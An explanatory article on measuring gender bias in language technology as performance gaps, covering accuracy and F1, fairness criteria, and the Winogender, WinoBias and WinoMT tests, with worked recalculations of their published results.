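# Measuring gender bias in language technology as a performance gap

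## What a performance gap between men and women means

Gender bias in language technology is unequal treatment of people by gender in software that reads or produces human language, such as translation tools and chatbots. One of the most common ways to measure it is to give a system a task with known answers, count how often it is right about men and how often it is right about women, and take the difference as the amount of bias. Orgad, Goldfarb-Tarrant and Belinkov (2022) call this kind of difference a performance gap in *How Gender Debiasing Affects Internal Model Representations, and Why It Matters*. Writers on the subject usually trace the practice to three tests from 2018, Winogender, WinoBias and GAP, in which a system has to identify whom a pronoun refers to.

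### The surgeon riddle

*Gender Bias in Coreference Resolution* (Rudinger, Naradowsky and colleagues, 2018), the paper that introduced Winogender, begins with an old riddle. A man and his son are in a car crash. The father dies and the boy reaches the hospital badly hurt, where the surgeon says, "I can't operate on this boy, he's my son!" The answer is that the surgeon is the boy's mother. Most people reportedly miss it because they have trouble taking "the surgeon" and "mother" to refer to the same person.

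The person a word refers to is its referent. In the riddle, "the surgeon", "I" and "my" share one referent, and "this boy", "he" and "my son" share another. Coreference resolution is the task of deciding which expressions in a text refer to the same person or thing. Other tasks, such as translation, depend on it. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in the standard textbook *Speech and Language Processing*, describe the translation of a Spanish newspaper article about a female professor. Spanish often drops the pronoun, so a translation program has to use earlier sentences to choose between "he said" and "she said", and here the program wrote "he".

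Software can fail at the riddle much as people do. Rudinger and colleagues show that a rule-based program from Stanford links "he" and "they" to "the surgeon", but not "she" in the same sentence.

### Scoring the answers

In the invented sentence "The surgeon phoned the patient because she had the test results," "she" is the surgeon. In another, "The surgeon phoned the patient because she had missed an appointment," "she" is the patient. Grammar allows either reading in both sentences, so the answer depends on meaning. The answers that the test counts as correct are called gold labels, and they usually come from human judges. The gold labels for these sentences stay the same if "he" replaces "she."

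Suppose a tester runs 100 such sentences with "he" and the same 100 with "she". The gold label is the surgeon in 60 of them and the patient in the other 40. The results here are invented too.

| | "He" (male referents) | "She" (female referents) | Male minus female |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gold label surgeon, system answers surgeon | 54 | 42 | |
| Gold label surgeon, system answers patient | 6 | 18 | |
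| Gold label patient, system answers surgeon | 10 | 6 | |
| Gold label patient, system answers patient | 30 | 34 | |
| Accuracy | 84% | 76% | +8 points |
| Precision for "surgeon" | 84.4% | 87.5% | −3.1 points |
| Recall for "surgeon" | 90% | 70% | +20 points |
| F1 for "surgeon" | 87.1% | 77.8% | +9.3 points |

Accuracy is the share of all answers that are right. Precision is the share of the system's "surgeon" answers that are right, which for "she" is 42 out of 48. Recall, also called the true positive rate, is the share of the real surgeons that the system found, which for "she" is 42 out of 60. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, 2PR/(P + R), and it stays close to the lower of the two.

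Accuracy alone is misleading when one answer is rare. If the surgeon were the right answer in only 5 sentences of 100, a system that never chose the surgeon would have 95 percent accuracy but zero recall for the surgeon. Full coreference systems also sort every expression in a document into clusters, one for each referent, rather than only choosing between two people. Jurafsky and Martin list five ways of computing precision and recall for these clusters, and an F1 score in a coreference paper is often an average over three of them.

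The last column of the table shows that the direction of the gap can depend on the metric. On the same 200 answers, recall is 20 points lower for women, but precision is 3 points higher. The system links "she" to the surgeon less often than it links "he", so it misses more female surgeons, but when it does make the link, it is slightly more often right.

### The general formula

Ethayarajh (2020), in *Is Your Classifier Actually Biased?*, gives a definition that covers most of these cases. Let y be the gold label, ŷ the system's answer, and c(y, ŷ) the cost of answering ŷ when y is correct. The gap between group A and group B is the difference in expected cost:

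gap = E_A[c(y, ŷ)] − E_B[c(y, ŷ)]

E is the average over a group's cases. The simplest cost is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, so the average cost is the error rate. With women as group A and men as group B, the difference in the table is 0.24 − 0.16 = 0.08, the same 8 points as male accuracy minus female accuracy. The average is defined over every case the system might meet, so a test set gives only an estimate, and Ethayarajh's main purpose was to put a confidence interval around it.

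Nothing in the formula is specific to gender. Ethayarajh applied it to genres of text, using the rate at which human annotators disagreed with the gold label as the cost. The rate was 15.4 percent on government documents and 12.4 percent on all other text. Ethayarajh calls this difference a bias in the technical sense but says it is not an important social one. Showing that a difference is a bias people should care about requires a further premise about what ought to be equal.

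### Three fairness criteria

*Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) sets out two such premises for decisions like lending and hiring. Equal opportunity requires the same true positive rate in both groups. In lending, this means that among people who would repay a loan, the same share of each group gets one. Equalized odds also requires the same false positive rate, so that among people who would default, the same share of each group gets a loan. The invented system meets neither requirement, because its true positive rates are 90 and 70 percent. Its false positive rates (the share of "patient" sentences that it answers with "surgeon") also differ, at 25 and 15 percent.

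Equal opportunity is a special case of the general formula. It includes only the cases whose gold label is the surgeon and assigns a loss of 1 to each one the system misses. The gap is then 0.30 − 0.10 = 0.20.

Equalized odds requires two differences, one for each gold label, to be zero. Ethayarajh proposes a single difference, in the error rate on gold-positive cases, but this leaves out false positives. Combining both kinds of error in one total does not help much, because a gap in one can cancel a gap in the other. If the four counts in the "she" column were changed to 46, 14, 2 and 38, both columns would show 84 percent accuracy and the accuracy gap would be zero. Yet the true positive rate would be 77 percent in the "she" column and 90 percent in the other, and the false positive rates would be 5 and 25 percent.

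Applying these criteria to pronouns instead of loans requires care, because the tester has to choose which answer counts as positive. With loans, approval is clearly the positive decision because people want the loan. If "patient" is the positive answer in the pronoun test, the original table gives true positive rates of 75 percent for men and 85 percent for women, and the equal-opportunity gap changes sign.

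The third criterion, demographic parity, requires only that the system give the positive answer equally often for both groups. The invented system answers "surgeon" 64 times for "he" and 48 times for "she", a difference of 16 points. A tester can calculate this difference without gold labels, which is convenient where none exist. Hardt and colleagues, drawing on earlier work by Dwork and colleagues, object that a lender could meet the requirement by accepting qualified people from one group and unqualified people from the other, as long as the percentages matched. They also object that a perfect system can fail the criterion. If 60 of the 100 men in a test were surgeons and only 40 of the 100 women, a system that made no mistakes would answer "surgeon" 60 times for the men and 40 times for the women. Its prediction gap would be 20 points, although its performance gap would be zero. A perfect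 system always satisfies equalized odds. The second objection does not apply to matched sentences like the ones above, because their male and female versions are designed to have the same gold labels.

### Why researchers adopted the definition

One advantage of a performance gap is that it measures something the system does. The main alternative is an intrinsic measure, a score taken from a model's internal representations, such as whether male names lie closer than female names to "career" in the space of numbers the model uses to represent words. Orgad and Belinkov (2022), in *Choose Your Lenses*, compare the two using the example of a program that filters job applications. If its true positive rate is higher for men, it clearly does harm, because it passes over a larger share of qualified women than of qualified men. But if male names lie closer to "career", Orgad and Belinkov write,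 "the consequences are unclear." *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias* (2020) likewise recommends testing for bias directly in the application that might do the harm.

The gap is also easy to calculate. Hardt and colleagues call their criteria "oblivious", meaning that they depend only on the gold label, the system's answer and the person's group. In a yes-or-no task with two groups, the eight counts in the table contain all the information needed. A tester needs no access to the system's workings, which companies often keep secret. But the tester cannot tell from the counts why the gap exists. Hardt and colleagues prove that two situations can produce identical statistics even when they have different causes and people would intuitively judge their fairness differently. The same 8-point gap could arise because the system relies on a stereotype about surgeons or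 because the sentences about women happened to be harder.

Another premise is that gender should not affect the right answer. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2018), whose WinoBias paper is also titled *Gender Bias in Coreference Resolution*, state that the pronoun's gender is irrelevant to the decision, and that a system passes only if it links pronouns equally well whether the correct link fits the occupational stereotype or contradicts it. Rudinger and colleagues wrote their sentences to the same rule. Testers therefore don't have to argue about what a fair share of loans or jobs would be, since any answer that changes with the pronoun must be wrong at least once. But the premise is about gold labels and does not guarantee that two sets of sentences are equally difficult, which matters a good deal when the sentences differ in more than the pronoun.

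### The definition in 2026

Researchers still commonly use this definition. Jurafsky and Martin's January 2026 draft explains gender bias in coreference through accuracy gaps on WinoBias and GAP. In *Context-Aware Counterfactual Data Augmentation for Gender Bias Mitigation in Language Models*, Parihar, Parde and colleagues (2026) test whether retraining a model on gender-swapped sentences makes it less biased. One of their measures is the difference in true positive rate between men and women when the model predicts occupations from biographies, and they treat a difference of zero as no bias. *The Confidence Trap* (2026) also compares male and female pronouns on WinoBias, but replaces accuracy with calibration error, the mismatch between how confident a model is and how often it is right.

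In *Gender Bias in Vision-Language In-Context Learning*, Xiang, Nakashima and Garcia (2026) measure the gap in six models that process both images and text. Their primary measure of bias is the error rate on men minus the error rate on women, so a negative number means a higher error rate on women. In one task, the model sees a photograph of a person at work and continues a phrase such as "the doctor and" with "his" or "her". MiniCPM-o 2.6 scored −27.5 points on this task, making 19 more errors on 69 images of women than on 69 images of men. When the same model wrote captions for a different set of photographs, it scored −0.09. Phi-3.5-vision scored +13 on the pronoun task and −0.09 on the captions. Xiang and colleagues conclude that judging bias from a single dataset or task risks overgeneralizing. Their scoring rule may explain some of the difference between the tasks, since it counts a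 caption with no gendered word as correct.

The pronoun and caption tasks also depart from the 2018 reasoning that gender is irrelevant to the right answer, because the gold label is now the gender of the person in the picture. Only the requirement that mistakes fall equally on men and women remains.

### Four quantities under one name

"Gender bias" in a paper may refer to any of four measures. The male–female gap is performance on male referents minus performance on female referents. The stereotype gap is performance on cases that match an occupational gender stereotype, such as a male surgeon or a female nurse, minus performance on cases that go against it. The flip rate is the share of minimal pairs (two sentences that differ only in a gendered word) for which the system gives different answers. The prediction gap is a difference between the system's outputs for men and for women, such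 as the 64 and 48 "surgeon" answers above, calculated without a gold label.

Orgad and Belinkov class the male–female gap and the stereotype gap as measures of performance because both need gold labels. They class the flip rate and the prediction gap as measures of prediction because neither needs them. Still, if both sentences in a pair have the same gold label, a flip means that at least one of the two answers is wrong, although the flip rate doesn't show which. Rudinger and colleagues report the flip rate before their other figures.

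## The Winogender test and what its authors measured

Winogender is a set of 720 short English sentences, each containing a pronoun and two people it could refer to. Rudinger and colleagues at Johns Hopkins University adapted the format from Winograd schemas, which Hector Levesque and colleagues proposed in 2011 as a test of machine reasoning. A Winograd schema is a pair of sentences that differ by a word or two, and the difference changes what the pronoun refers to.

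### Building the sentences

Rudinger and colleagues chose 60 one-word occupations, such as doctor, librarian and firefighter, for which the US Bureau of Labor Statistics publishes the percentage of workers who are women. For each occupation they wrote two sentence templates, each containing the worker, a second person called the "participant", and a pronoun. The pronoun refers to the worker in one template and to the participant in the other.

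Both templates for the paramedic begin "The paramedic performed CPR on the passenger even though she". If the sentence ends with "knew it was too late", she is the paramedic. If it ends with "was already dead", she is the passenger. Only the ending can settle the question, because everything before it is the same. A system that ignores the ending and picks the paramedic both times gets one sentence right and one wrong. (Some of the other pairs break this pattern, and Gautam, Steuer and colleagues (2024) repaired them in a revised test, *WinoPron*.)

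Each template has six versions. The participant is either specific ("the passenger") or "someone", and the pronoun is "she", "he" or "they". Sixty occupations with two templates each give 120 templates, and the six versions of each make 720 sentences, 240 for each pronoun. The male and female sentences form 240 minimal pairs.

The gold labels are the answers the authors intended. To check that other English speakers agreed, they hired workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk and collected ten answers for each of the 720 sentences. Of the 7,200 answers, 94.9 percent matched the intended one. The majority answer matched for all but two sentences, both of which used "they". The workers also answered some of the original Winograd sentences, where they gave the intended answer 86.5 percent of the time. People find the Winogender sentences easy, so ambiguity is unlikely to explain a system's errors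 on them.

### The three systems

The authors tested three publicly available coreference systems. The oldest, a rule-based program from Stanford (2011), applies hand-written rules in order, starting with the most precise. It identifies the gender of each expression in its first stage, and all the later rules can use that information. The statistical system, by Greg Durrett and Dan Klein (2013), learns from data how much weight to give to simple features of the text, which could include the combination of a particular occupation with a particular pronoun. If an occupation is rare in the training data, a few examples can make the system overconfident about that occupation's gender. The third system, by Kevin Clark and Christopher Manning (2016), uses a neural network to score the possible referents.

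All three also use a list of gender counts for English nouns, which Shane Bergsma and Dekang Lin estimated from 85 gigabytes of news text on the web and published in 2006. According to the list, 9.2 percent of mentions of "doctor" are female.

### Flip rates and pronoun preferences

| | Rule-based | Statistical | Neural |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flip rate, "he" and "she" | 68% | 28% | 13% |
| "He" linked to the occupation | 72% | 71% | 87% |
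| "She" linked to the occupation | 29% | 63% | 80% |
| "They" linked to the occupation | 1% | 50% | 36% |

A perfect system would have a flip rate of zero. The rule-based system changed its answer in 68 percent of the pairs, or about 163 of 240, and the neural system did so in about 31 pairs.

A flip rate does not show the direction of a bias, because it would be the same if "he" and "she" traded places in every sentence. The paper therefore also reports how often each system linked each pronoun to the occupation. The occupation is the right answer in exactly half the sentences for every pronoun, so a perfect system would score 50 percent in each of the last three rows. All three systems linked "he" to the occupation more often than "she", by 43, 8 and 7 percentage points.

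These differences can be much smaller than the flip rates because flips in opposite directions cancel. The statistical system changed 28 percent of its answers, but the net shift was 8 points. If all of those changes involved the occupation, the system linked only "he" to the occupation in 18 percent of pairs and only "she" in 10 percent.

The systems often linked "they" to neither person, perhaps, the authors suggest, because "they" can also be plural. The rule-based system's 1 percent may therefore have more to do with grammatical number than with gender. Gautam and colleagues also found that 17 percent of the templates need rewording for "they" ("he was" becomes "they were"), which makes comparing "they" with "he" less clean than comparing "she" with "he". On their revised sentences, two newer coreference systems did well with "he" and "she" but scored close to chance with singular "they".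 The general-purpose language model FLAN-T5 showed no large difference between pronouns, so the sentences alone can't explain the low scores.

### Comparing the systems with the world and with text

The authors then asked whether the systems' preferences followed real gender patterns in occupations. They gave each occupation a preference score, the percentage of its "she" sentences in which the system chose the occupation minus the same percentage for "he". A score of +100 means the system always linked "she" to the occupation and never "he", −100 means the reverse, and zero means no difference. Each occupation has only four sentences per pronoun, so its score moves in steps of 25 points.

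They correlated these scores with the percentage of women in each occupation and with the percentage of female mentions in the Bergsma and Lin list.

| Correlation (r) of the preference score with | Rule-based | Statistical | Neural |
|---|---|---|---|
| Female share of mentions in text | 0.87 | 0.46 | 0.35 |
| Female share of US workers | 0.55 | 0.31 | 0.31 |

All six correlations are positive, so the more female an occupation is, in the workforce or in text, the more the systems tend to favor "she" for it. Squaring r gives the share of the variation between occupations that a straight line can account for. This share is about 76 percent for the rule-based system and the text list, and about 10 percent for the neural system and employment. The systems use the text list directly, which probably helps explain why their preferences follow it more closely than they follow employment.

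A correlation is also a poor measure of how large a preference is. If every occupation's score shrank by half, the correlation would stay the same. The statistical and neural systems have the same correlation with employment, 0.31, although one flipped more than twice as often as the other.

"Gender Bias in Coreference Resolution" uses the word "manager" to show how a moderate imbalance can become an absolute one. Women were 38.5 percent of US managers in the employment figures, but only 5.18 percent of mentions of "manager" in the text list were female, and the systems' answers included no female managers. One reason is that a coreference system has to make a choice each time. If it always chooses the more likely gender, a 60–40 split in its data becomes 100–0 in its answers. Another is that the text list is itself skewed toward men. It correlates with employment (r = 0.67) but gives a lower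 female percentage for most occupations. The paper describes the combined effect as an amplification of bias from one stage of a language system to the next.

### "Gotcha" sentences

None of these measures uses the gold labels. "Gender Bias in Coreference Resolution" uses them to compare the systems' accuracy on "gotcha" and non-gotcha sentences. A gotcha is a sentence that a system relying on occupational stereotypes would tend to get wrong.

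A sentence can be a gotcha in two ways. The first is when the right answer is the occupation but a stereotype counts against it. In one test sentence, a librarian helps a child pick out a book "because he liked to encourage reading". "He" is the librarian, but most librarians are women. The second is when the right answer is the participant but the stereotype favors the occupation. If a sentence mentions a librarian and a child, and "she" is the child, a system might wrongly choose the librarian. For occupations in which women are the minority, "he" and "she" are swapped.

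The paper gives these accuracies:

| | Rule-based | Statistical | Neural |
|---|---|---|---|
| Female, not a gotcha | 38.3% | 50.8% | 50.8% |
| Female, gotcha | 10.0% | 45.8% | 36.7% |
| Male, not a gotcha | 51.7% | 61.7% | 49.2% |
| Male, gotcha | 37.5% | 40.0% | 46.7% |

Every system did worse on gotchas, for both pronouns. Overall accuracy was also low, at about 34, 50 and 46 percent across all the male and female sentences. Choosing at random between the two people would give 50 percent on average. A coreference system can score below that if it often links the pronoun to neither person.

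### Two gaps from one table

The paper reports these accuracies but not the differences between them. The male–female gap and the stereotype gap below are calculated from its table.

Each of the four groups contains 120 sentences, because there are 60 occupations and two kinds of participant, and exactly one of the two templates for each occupation and gendered pronoun is a gotcha. The percentages can therefore be converted to whole numbers of right answers. The rule-based system's 51.7 and 37.5 percent on male sentences are 62 and 45 right answers, or 107 out of 240. On female sentences it had 46 and 12, or 58 out of 240. The difference is 49 answers, a gap of 20.4 percentage points.

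| | Rule-based | Statistical | Neural |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers, male (of 240) | 107 | 122 | 115 |
| Right answers, female (of 240) | 58 | 116 | 105 |
| **Male–female gap** | 20.4 points | 2.5 points | 4.2 points |
| Right answers, non-gotcha (of 240) | 108 | 135 | 120 |
| Right answers, gotcha (of 240) | 57 | 103 | 100 |
| **Stereotype gap** | 21.3 points | 13.3 points | 8.3 points |

(Averaging the paper's rounded percentages gives almost the same gaps, with 20.5, 2.6 and 13.4 in place of 20.4, 2.5 and 13.3.)

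The statistical system has the smallest male–female gap and the neural system has the smallest stereotype gap, so which system is least biased depends on which gap the tester calculates. The neural system also has the lowest flip rate and the smallest difference in pronoun preference, though that difference is only slightly smaller than the statistical system's (7 points versus 8). The rule-based system does worst on all four measures.

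The statistical system's advantage on the male–female gap is slight. Its gap is 6 right answers, compared with 10 for the other system, and even the larger gap, 4.2 points, would need a significance test to rule out chance. The stereotype gaps of the same two systems are larger, at 32 and 20 answers respectively.

The two gaps can differ so much because a template that is a gotcha with "she" is not a gotcha with "he", and vice versa. The templates therefore fall into two sets, one in which the stereotype helps "he" and one in which it helps "she". In the templates that help "he", the statistical system was right 61.7 percent of the time with "he" and 45.8 percent with "she", an advantage of 15.8 points for "he". In the templates that help "she", it was right 50.8 percent of the time with "she" and 40.0 percent with "he", an advantage of 10.8 points for "she". The stereotype gap is the average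 of these two advantages:

(15.8 + 10.8) / 2 = 13.3

The male–female gap subtracts one from the other before halving:

(15.8 − 10.8) / 2 = 2.5

So a system can rely heavily on stereotypes and still be about equally accurate for men and women, as long as the stereotypes help each about equally often. The rule-based system was 41.7 points more accurate with "he" in the templates that help "he", but only 0.8 points more accurate with "she" in the templates that help "she". The second advantage offset very little of the first, so the system's two gaps are nearly the same size.

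Sun, Gaut and colleagues (2019), in *Mitigating Gender Bias in Natural Language Processing*, warn about this kind of cancellation with an invented example. Suppose a system correctly links women to "secretary" 60 percent of the time and men 20 percent, and the numbers are reversed for "doctor". Average accuracy is 40 percent for both genders, even though the system treats them differently.

### Why a preference score of zero does not imply accuracy

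In the paper's graphs of preference scores, a dotted line at zero represents a hypothetical system with 100 percent accuracy. Such a system would score zero for every occupation because it would link "he" and "she" to the occupation equally often, but a system that scores zero is not necessarily accurate.

A system that always chose the occupation would also score zero. Its flip rate, male–female gap and stereotype gap would be zero too, even though it would be wrong in half the sentences.

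The preference score can be zero even when the accuracy gap is as large as possible. Suppose that for one occupation a system answers every "he" sentence correctly and chooses the wrong person in every "she" sentence. It links "he" to the occupation in the two sentences where that is right, and "she" to the occupation in the two sentences where that is wrong. Both percentages are 50, so the preference score is zero, but the male–female gap is 100 points and every pair is a flip.

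The flip rate would catch this second system but not the first, which never changes its answer. *SuperGLUE* (2019), a collection of tests for comparing language models, therefore reports accuracy next to a "gender parity score", the percentage of minimal pairs in which the answer stays the same, or 100 minus the flip rate. Its version of Winogender leaves out "they" and turns the task into a yes-or-no question about whether one sentence follows from another. A system that always gives the same answer gets perfect parity and 50 percent accuracy. BERT, then a leading language model, had a parity score of 97.8 but an accuracy of only 51.7 percent, so its near-perfect parity meant very little. For comparison, crowdworkers scored 99.3 on parity and 99.7 percent on accuracy.

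Parity and accuracy can also improve together. *Fewer Errors, but More Stereotypes?* (2022) found that larger models in each model family scored higher on both in this version of the test.

### How later papers described the test

The main measures in the 2018 paper were the flip rate and the difference in pronoun preference, neither of which is a performance gap. The paper uses accuracy only to compare gotchas with other sentences. Later papers have often described the work differently.

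Sun and colleagues discuss Winogender under the heading of performance differences across genders, and write that Rudinger and colleagues examined how the "performance difference between genders" for each occupation correlates with employment statistics. But Rudinger and colleagues correlated the preference score, which compares a system's answers without checking whether they are right. Kocijan, Camburu and Lukasiewicz (2021), in *The Gap on GAP*, group Winogender with several other tests and say that these works usually define bias as the difference or ratio between a model's performance on two groups. This summary is fair for the tests as a whole but fits Winogender least well.

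*WinoGrande* (2019), which introduced a much larger set of Winograd-style problems, formally defined bias on Winogender as a performance gap. The gap is accuracy on other sentences minus accuracy on gotchas, calculated separately for female and male pronouns. For the rule-based system, the gaps are 28.3 points for female pronouns and 14.2 for male pronouns, and their average is the stereotype gap calculated above. Orgad and Belinkov likewise list the stereotype gap as Winogender's original metric. They list the male–female gap and the flip rate as other measures that can be calculated from the same sentences, even though the flip rate is the first result in the original paper.

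These relabelings are understandable because the sentences have gold labels, which anyone can use to calculate accuracy. Stańczak and Augenstein (2021), in *A Survey on Gender Bias in Natural Language Processing*, also treat coreference as a natural place for performance-based measures. But they warn that defining bias as a loss of performance risks capturing it only where it affects performance, and that removing bias could then become just a way to improve a model. *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (2022) stays closer to the original purpose, saying that Winogender is meant to help analyze gender bias, not to measure model performance.

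Some recent work compares male and female accuracy directly. *Correct-Detect* (2025) used a different set of coreference sentences and found that GPT-4o was right on 34.9 percent of those with female pronouns and names, and 52.3 percent of those with male ones. People were right on 49.1 and 52.9 percent. Researchers also still use Winogender with other measures. *The Confidence Trap* used it to compare calibration error for male and female pronouns, and found that GPT-J-6B, the model with the lowest overall error, had substantially higher error for female pronouns.

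### Presence and absence of bias

Rudinger and colleagues say that the Winogender test has high positive predictive value and low negative predictive value. This means that a positive result is good evidence that a system has gender bias, but a negative result is only weak evidence that it doesn't, because the system may be biased in ways the sentences don't measure. The test covers only occupations, and the researchers suggest extending it to other kinds of bias.

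People have implicit biases, as the surgeon riddle suggests, so "Gender Bias in Coreference Resolution" also treats human judgments as a minimum that a fair system should reach, not as the final standard.

In 2019 *WinoGrande* tested RoBERTa, an improved version of BERT, after training it further on *WinoGrande*'s own problems. Its accuracy was 97.5 percent on female non-gotchas and male gotchas, and 96.7 percent on the other two groups. That is 233 right answers out of 240 for each gender, and the same for gotchas and for non-gotchas, so both gaps are exactly zero. The Winogender paper cautions that such a result does not prove a model is unbiased. *WinoGrande* also warns that models may get high scores on tests of this kind by exploiting accidental patterns in the sentences.

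## Choosing which gap to calculate

On Winogender, the statistical system had the smallest male–female gap and the neural system had the smallest stereotype gap. A tester who wants a single number has to decide which gap matters. The tester also has to choose a score, such as accuracy or F1, and decide whether to subtract or divide the two scores. Any of these choices can change which system looks less biased.

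### Two gaps from four scores

Both gaps come from the same four scores. Let m₁ be a system's score on men in stereotypically male occupations and m₂ its score on men in stereotypically female ones. Let w₁ and w₂ be its scores on women in the same two groups of occupations. If the test has the same number of cases of each kind, then

male–female gap = (m₁ + m₂)/2 − (w₁ + w₂)/2

stereotype gap = (m₁ + w₂)/2 − (m₂ + w₁)/2

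The first formula compares men with women, whatever their jobs. The second compares people whose jobs fit the stereotype with people whose jobs go against it, whatever their gender. Two invented systems show how different the results can be.

| Accuracy | Men, male jobs (m₁) | Women, male jobs (w₁) | Men, female jobs (m₂) | Women, female jobs (w₂) | Male–female gap | Stereotype gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
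| System A | 90% | 50% | 90% | 50% | 40 points | 0 |
| System B | 90% | 50% | 50% | 90% | 0 | 40 points |

System A does worse with women than with men in every job. System B does worse with female carpenters and male nurses, but is equally accurate for men and women on average. Both systems are right 70 percent of the time overall, and they do equally poorly with female carpenters.

Adding the two gaps gives men's lead over women in male occupations (m₁ − w₁). Subtracting the stereotype gap from the male–female gap gives men's lead in female occupations (m₂ − w₂). Readers therefore need both gaps to work out men's lead within each group of occupations.

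*Debiasing Algorithm through Model Adaptation* (2023) calculates both gaps on WinoBias, as differences in accuracy. The original WinoBias paper used only the stereotype gap.

### WinoBias

Zhao and colleagues built WinoBias at about the same time as Rudinger and colleagues built Winogender. WinoBias is larger, with 3,160 sentences, and each sentence mentions two people by occupation. In US labor statistics for 2017, the share of women in its 40 occupations ranged from 2 percent for carpenters to 95 percent for secretaries. An occupation counts as stereotypically female if most of its workers are women. The dividing line falls between salespeople (48 percent) and editors (52 percent), so a male editor counts as going against a stereotype as much as a male secretary does.

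The sentences are of two types. In type 1, a reader can tell whom the pronoun refers to only from knowledge of the world, as in "The physician hired the secretary because he was overwhelmed with clients." In type 2, grammar helps as well. If a receptionist called the doctor "and told him about a new patient", "him" has to be the doctor, because the pronoun for the receptionist would be "himself". Each sentence has a male-pronoun version and a female-pronoun version, one of which fits the stereotype.

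A system passes the test if it does equally well on stereotypical and counter-stereotypical sentences of both types. Zhao and colleagues say the test can show that a system is biased but not that it is free of bias. System A above, for example, would pass despite its 40-point gap between men and women.

They tested Stanford's rule-based program, Durrett and Klein's statistical one, and a newer neural system that Kenton Lee and colleagues published in 2017. All three failed. These are the F1 scores on the development half of the data:

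| | Type 1, stereotypical | Type 1, counter-stereotypical | Gap | Type 2, stereotypical | Type 2, counter-stereotypical | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based | 76.7 | 37.5 | 39.2 | 50.5 | 29.2 | 21.3 |
| Statistical | 66.7 | 56.0 | 10.6 | 73.0 | 57.4 | 15.7 |
| Neural | 76.0 | 49.4 | 26.6 | 88.7 | 75.2 | 13.5 |

The six gaps average 21.1 points. For the rule-based and neural systems, the gap is about half as large on type 2 as on type 1, because grammar provides another clue in type 2. The statistical system's gap is larger on type 2, so an extra clue does not always narrow the gap.

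### Training on gender-swapped text

Zhao and colleagues then tried to remove the bias. One source was OntoNotes, the collection of real text the systems had trained on. Over 80 percent of the people and things that OntoNotes refers to with a gendered pronoun are male, and the male mentions are more than twice as likely to include a job title.

To balance the data, the researchers made a copy of OntoNotes with the genders reversed. They first replaced names with codes such as "E1", so that the copy would not refer to "John" as "she". Then they applied substitution rules, such as "she" to "he" and "mother" to "father", derived from crowdworkers' edits. They trained the neural system on both the original and the reversed copy. They also replaced its word embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent words, with a version that other researchers had altered to weaken gender associations.

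| Neural system, type 1 | Stereotypical | Counter-stereotypical | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original training | 76.0 | 49.4 | 26.6 |
| Names replaced, embeddings altered | 67.2 | 59.3 | 7.9 |
| Names replaced, swapped text added | 65.1 | 59.2 | 5.9 |
| All three changes | 63.9 | 62.8 | 1.1 |

Swapped text accounted for most of the reduction in the gap, but the gap fell to 1.1 points only with all three changes. On the held-out test half, the same changes reduced the gap from 27.2 to 2.1 points. Performance on ordinary OntoNotes text fell slightly, from 67.7 to 66.3.

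The average of the two type 1 scores also barely changed, from 62.7 to 63.4. The system gained 13.4 points on sentences where the stereotype had misled it, and lost 12.1 points on sentences where the stereotype had favored the right answer. The system therefore probably earned some of its original 76.0 by relying on the stereotype rather than the meaning of the sentence. The gap alone does not show whether it closed because one score rose or because the other fell.

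Zhao and colleagues also ran systems on gender-reversed OntoNotes text to see whether the bias appeared outside their own test, WinoBias. The neural system, trained with names replaced but without the other two changes, scored 66.4 on the original text and 65.9 on the reversed text. The statistical system fell from 61.3 to 60.3. They conclude that systems often ignore gender when they have enough other clues, and that WinoBias shows how systems behave on hard examples. The change may also be small because the score covers every entity in a document, including companies and places, so errors about women make up only a small part of it.

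### WinoMT and the gender of translated words

In pronoun resolution, the right answer is the same for "he" and "she", but the right translation often depends on which pronoun is used. The English word "doctor" has no gender, while Spanish requires a choice between "el doctor" and "la doctora". Sometimes only a pronoun in the English sentence shows which is correct, as in "The doctor asked the nurse to help her in the operation."

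Stanovsky, Smith and Zettlemoyer (2019), in *Evaluating Gender Bias in Machine Translation*, turned this into a test called WinoMT. They combined Winogender and WinoBias into 3,888 English sentences, of which 1,826 have a male referent, 1,822 a female one, and 240 a "they". The test has three steps:

1. The system translates every sentence into a language with grammatical gender.
2. An alignment program finds the word in the translation that corresponds to the English occupation.
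3. Another program reads that word's gender from its ending or its article, and the tester compares it with the gender of the English pronoun.

The test doesn't require reference translations, so it is easy to extend to new languages. Stanovsky and colleagues ran it on four commercial and two academic systems in eight languages. Every system had a positive stereotype gap in every language it was tested on, and nearly all did better on men than on women.

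The automatic steps make mistakes, so the researchers had native speakers mark the gender of the translated word in samples of 100 sentences. Two people marked each sentence, for 9,600 judgments in total. The program's labels matched theirs 87 percent of the time on average, and more than 85 percent of the time for every language and system. The native speakers agreed with each other only 90 percent of the time, partly because some translations made no sense.

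Random mistakes would mostly shrink a gap. If the program had swapped male and female in 13 percent of sentences at random, a true accuracy gap of 30 points would have appeared as about 22 points. Mistakes that affect one gender more often are a greater problem. For instance, Spanish "sastre" (tailor) has no feminine form, so a system can't produce one.

Kocmi, Limisiewicz and Stanovsky (2020), in *Gender Coreference and Bias Evaluation at WMT 2020*, extended the test to Czech and Polish and applied it to systems in an annual translation competition. They listed the possible forms of each occupation, which raised the program's accuracy to 96.3 percent for Czech and 98.8 percent for Polish. They also identified 16 English words, including "surgeon" and "mechanic", whose Polish equivalents have no feminine form in a major dictionary. Translators can add "pani" (Mrs.) before the masculine word,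 and the test accepts this, but the systems got the female gender right in only 1.5 percent of such cases. Some of the male–female gap in Polish therefore comes from the language's vocabulary.

### A gap of zero and a gap of 30

The two gaps differ most clearly in the results for Microsoft Translator from English into German. Its accuracy was 74.1 percent, its male–female gap was 0.0 points and its stereotype gap was 30.2 points. It was the least biased system in the study by the male–female gap, but the most biased of the four commercial systems translating into German by the stereotype gap. It was also the most accurate of those four.

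By the formulas above, men led women by 0.0 + 30.2 = 30.2 points in male occupations, and women led men by the same amount in female ones. If accuracy on these sentences averaged about 74 percent, it was about 89 percent when the person's gender fit the occupation's stereotype and about 59 percent when it did not. Google Translate's gaps for German were both 12.5 points, so men led by 25 points in male occupations and neither gender led in female ones.

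This arithmetic is approximate because the two published gaps use different scores. The WinoMT paper describes both as differences in F1, but Kappl (2025) points out in *Are All Spanish Doctors Male?* that the published code calculates the stereotype gap from accuracy.

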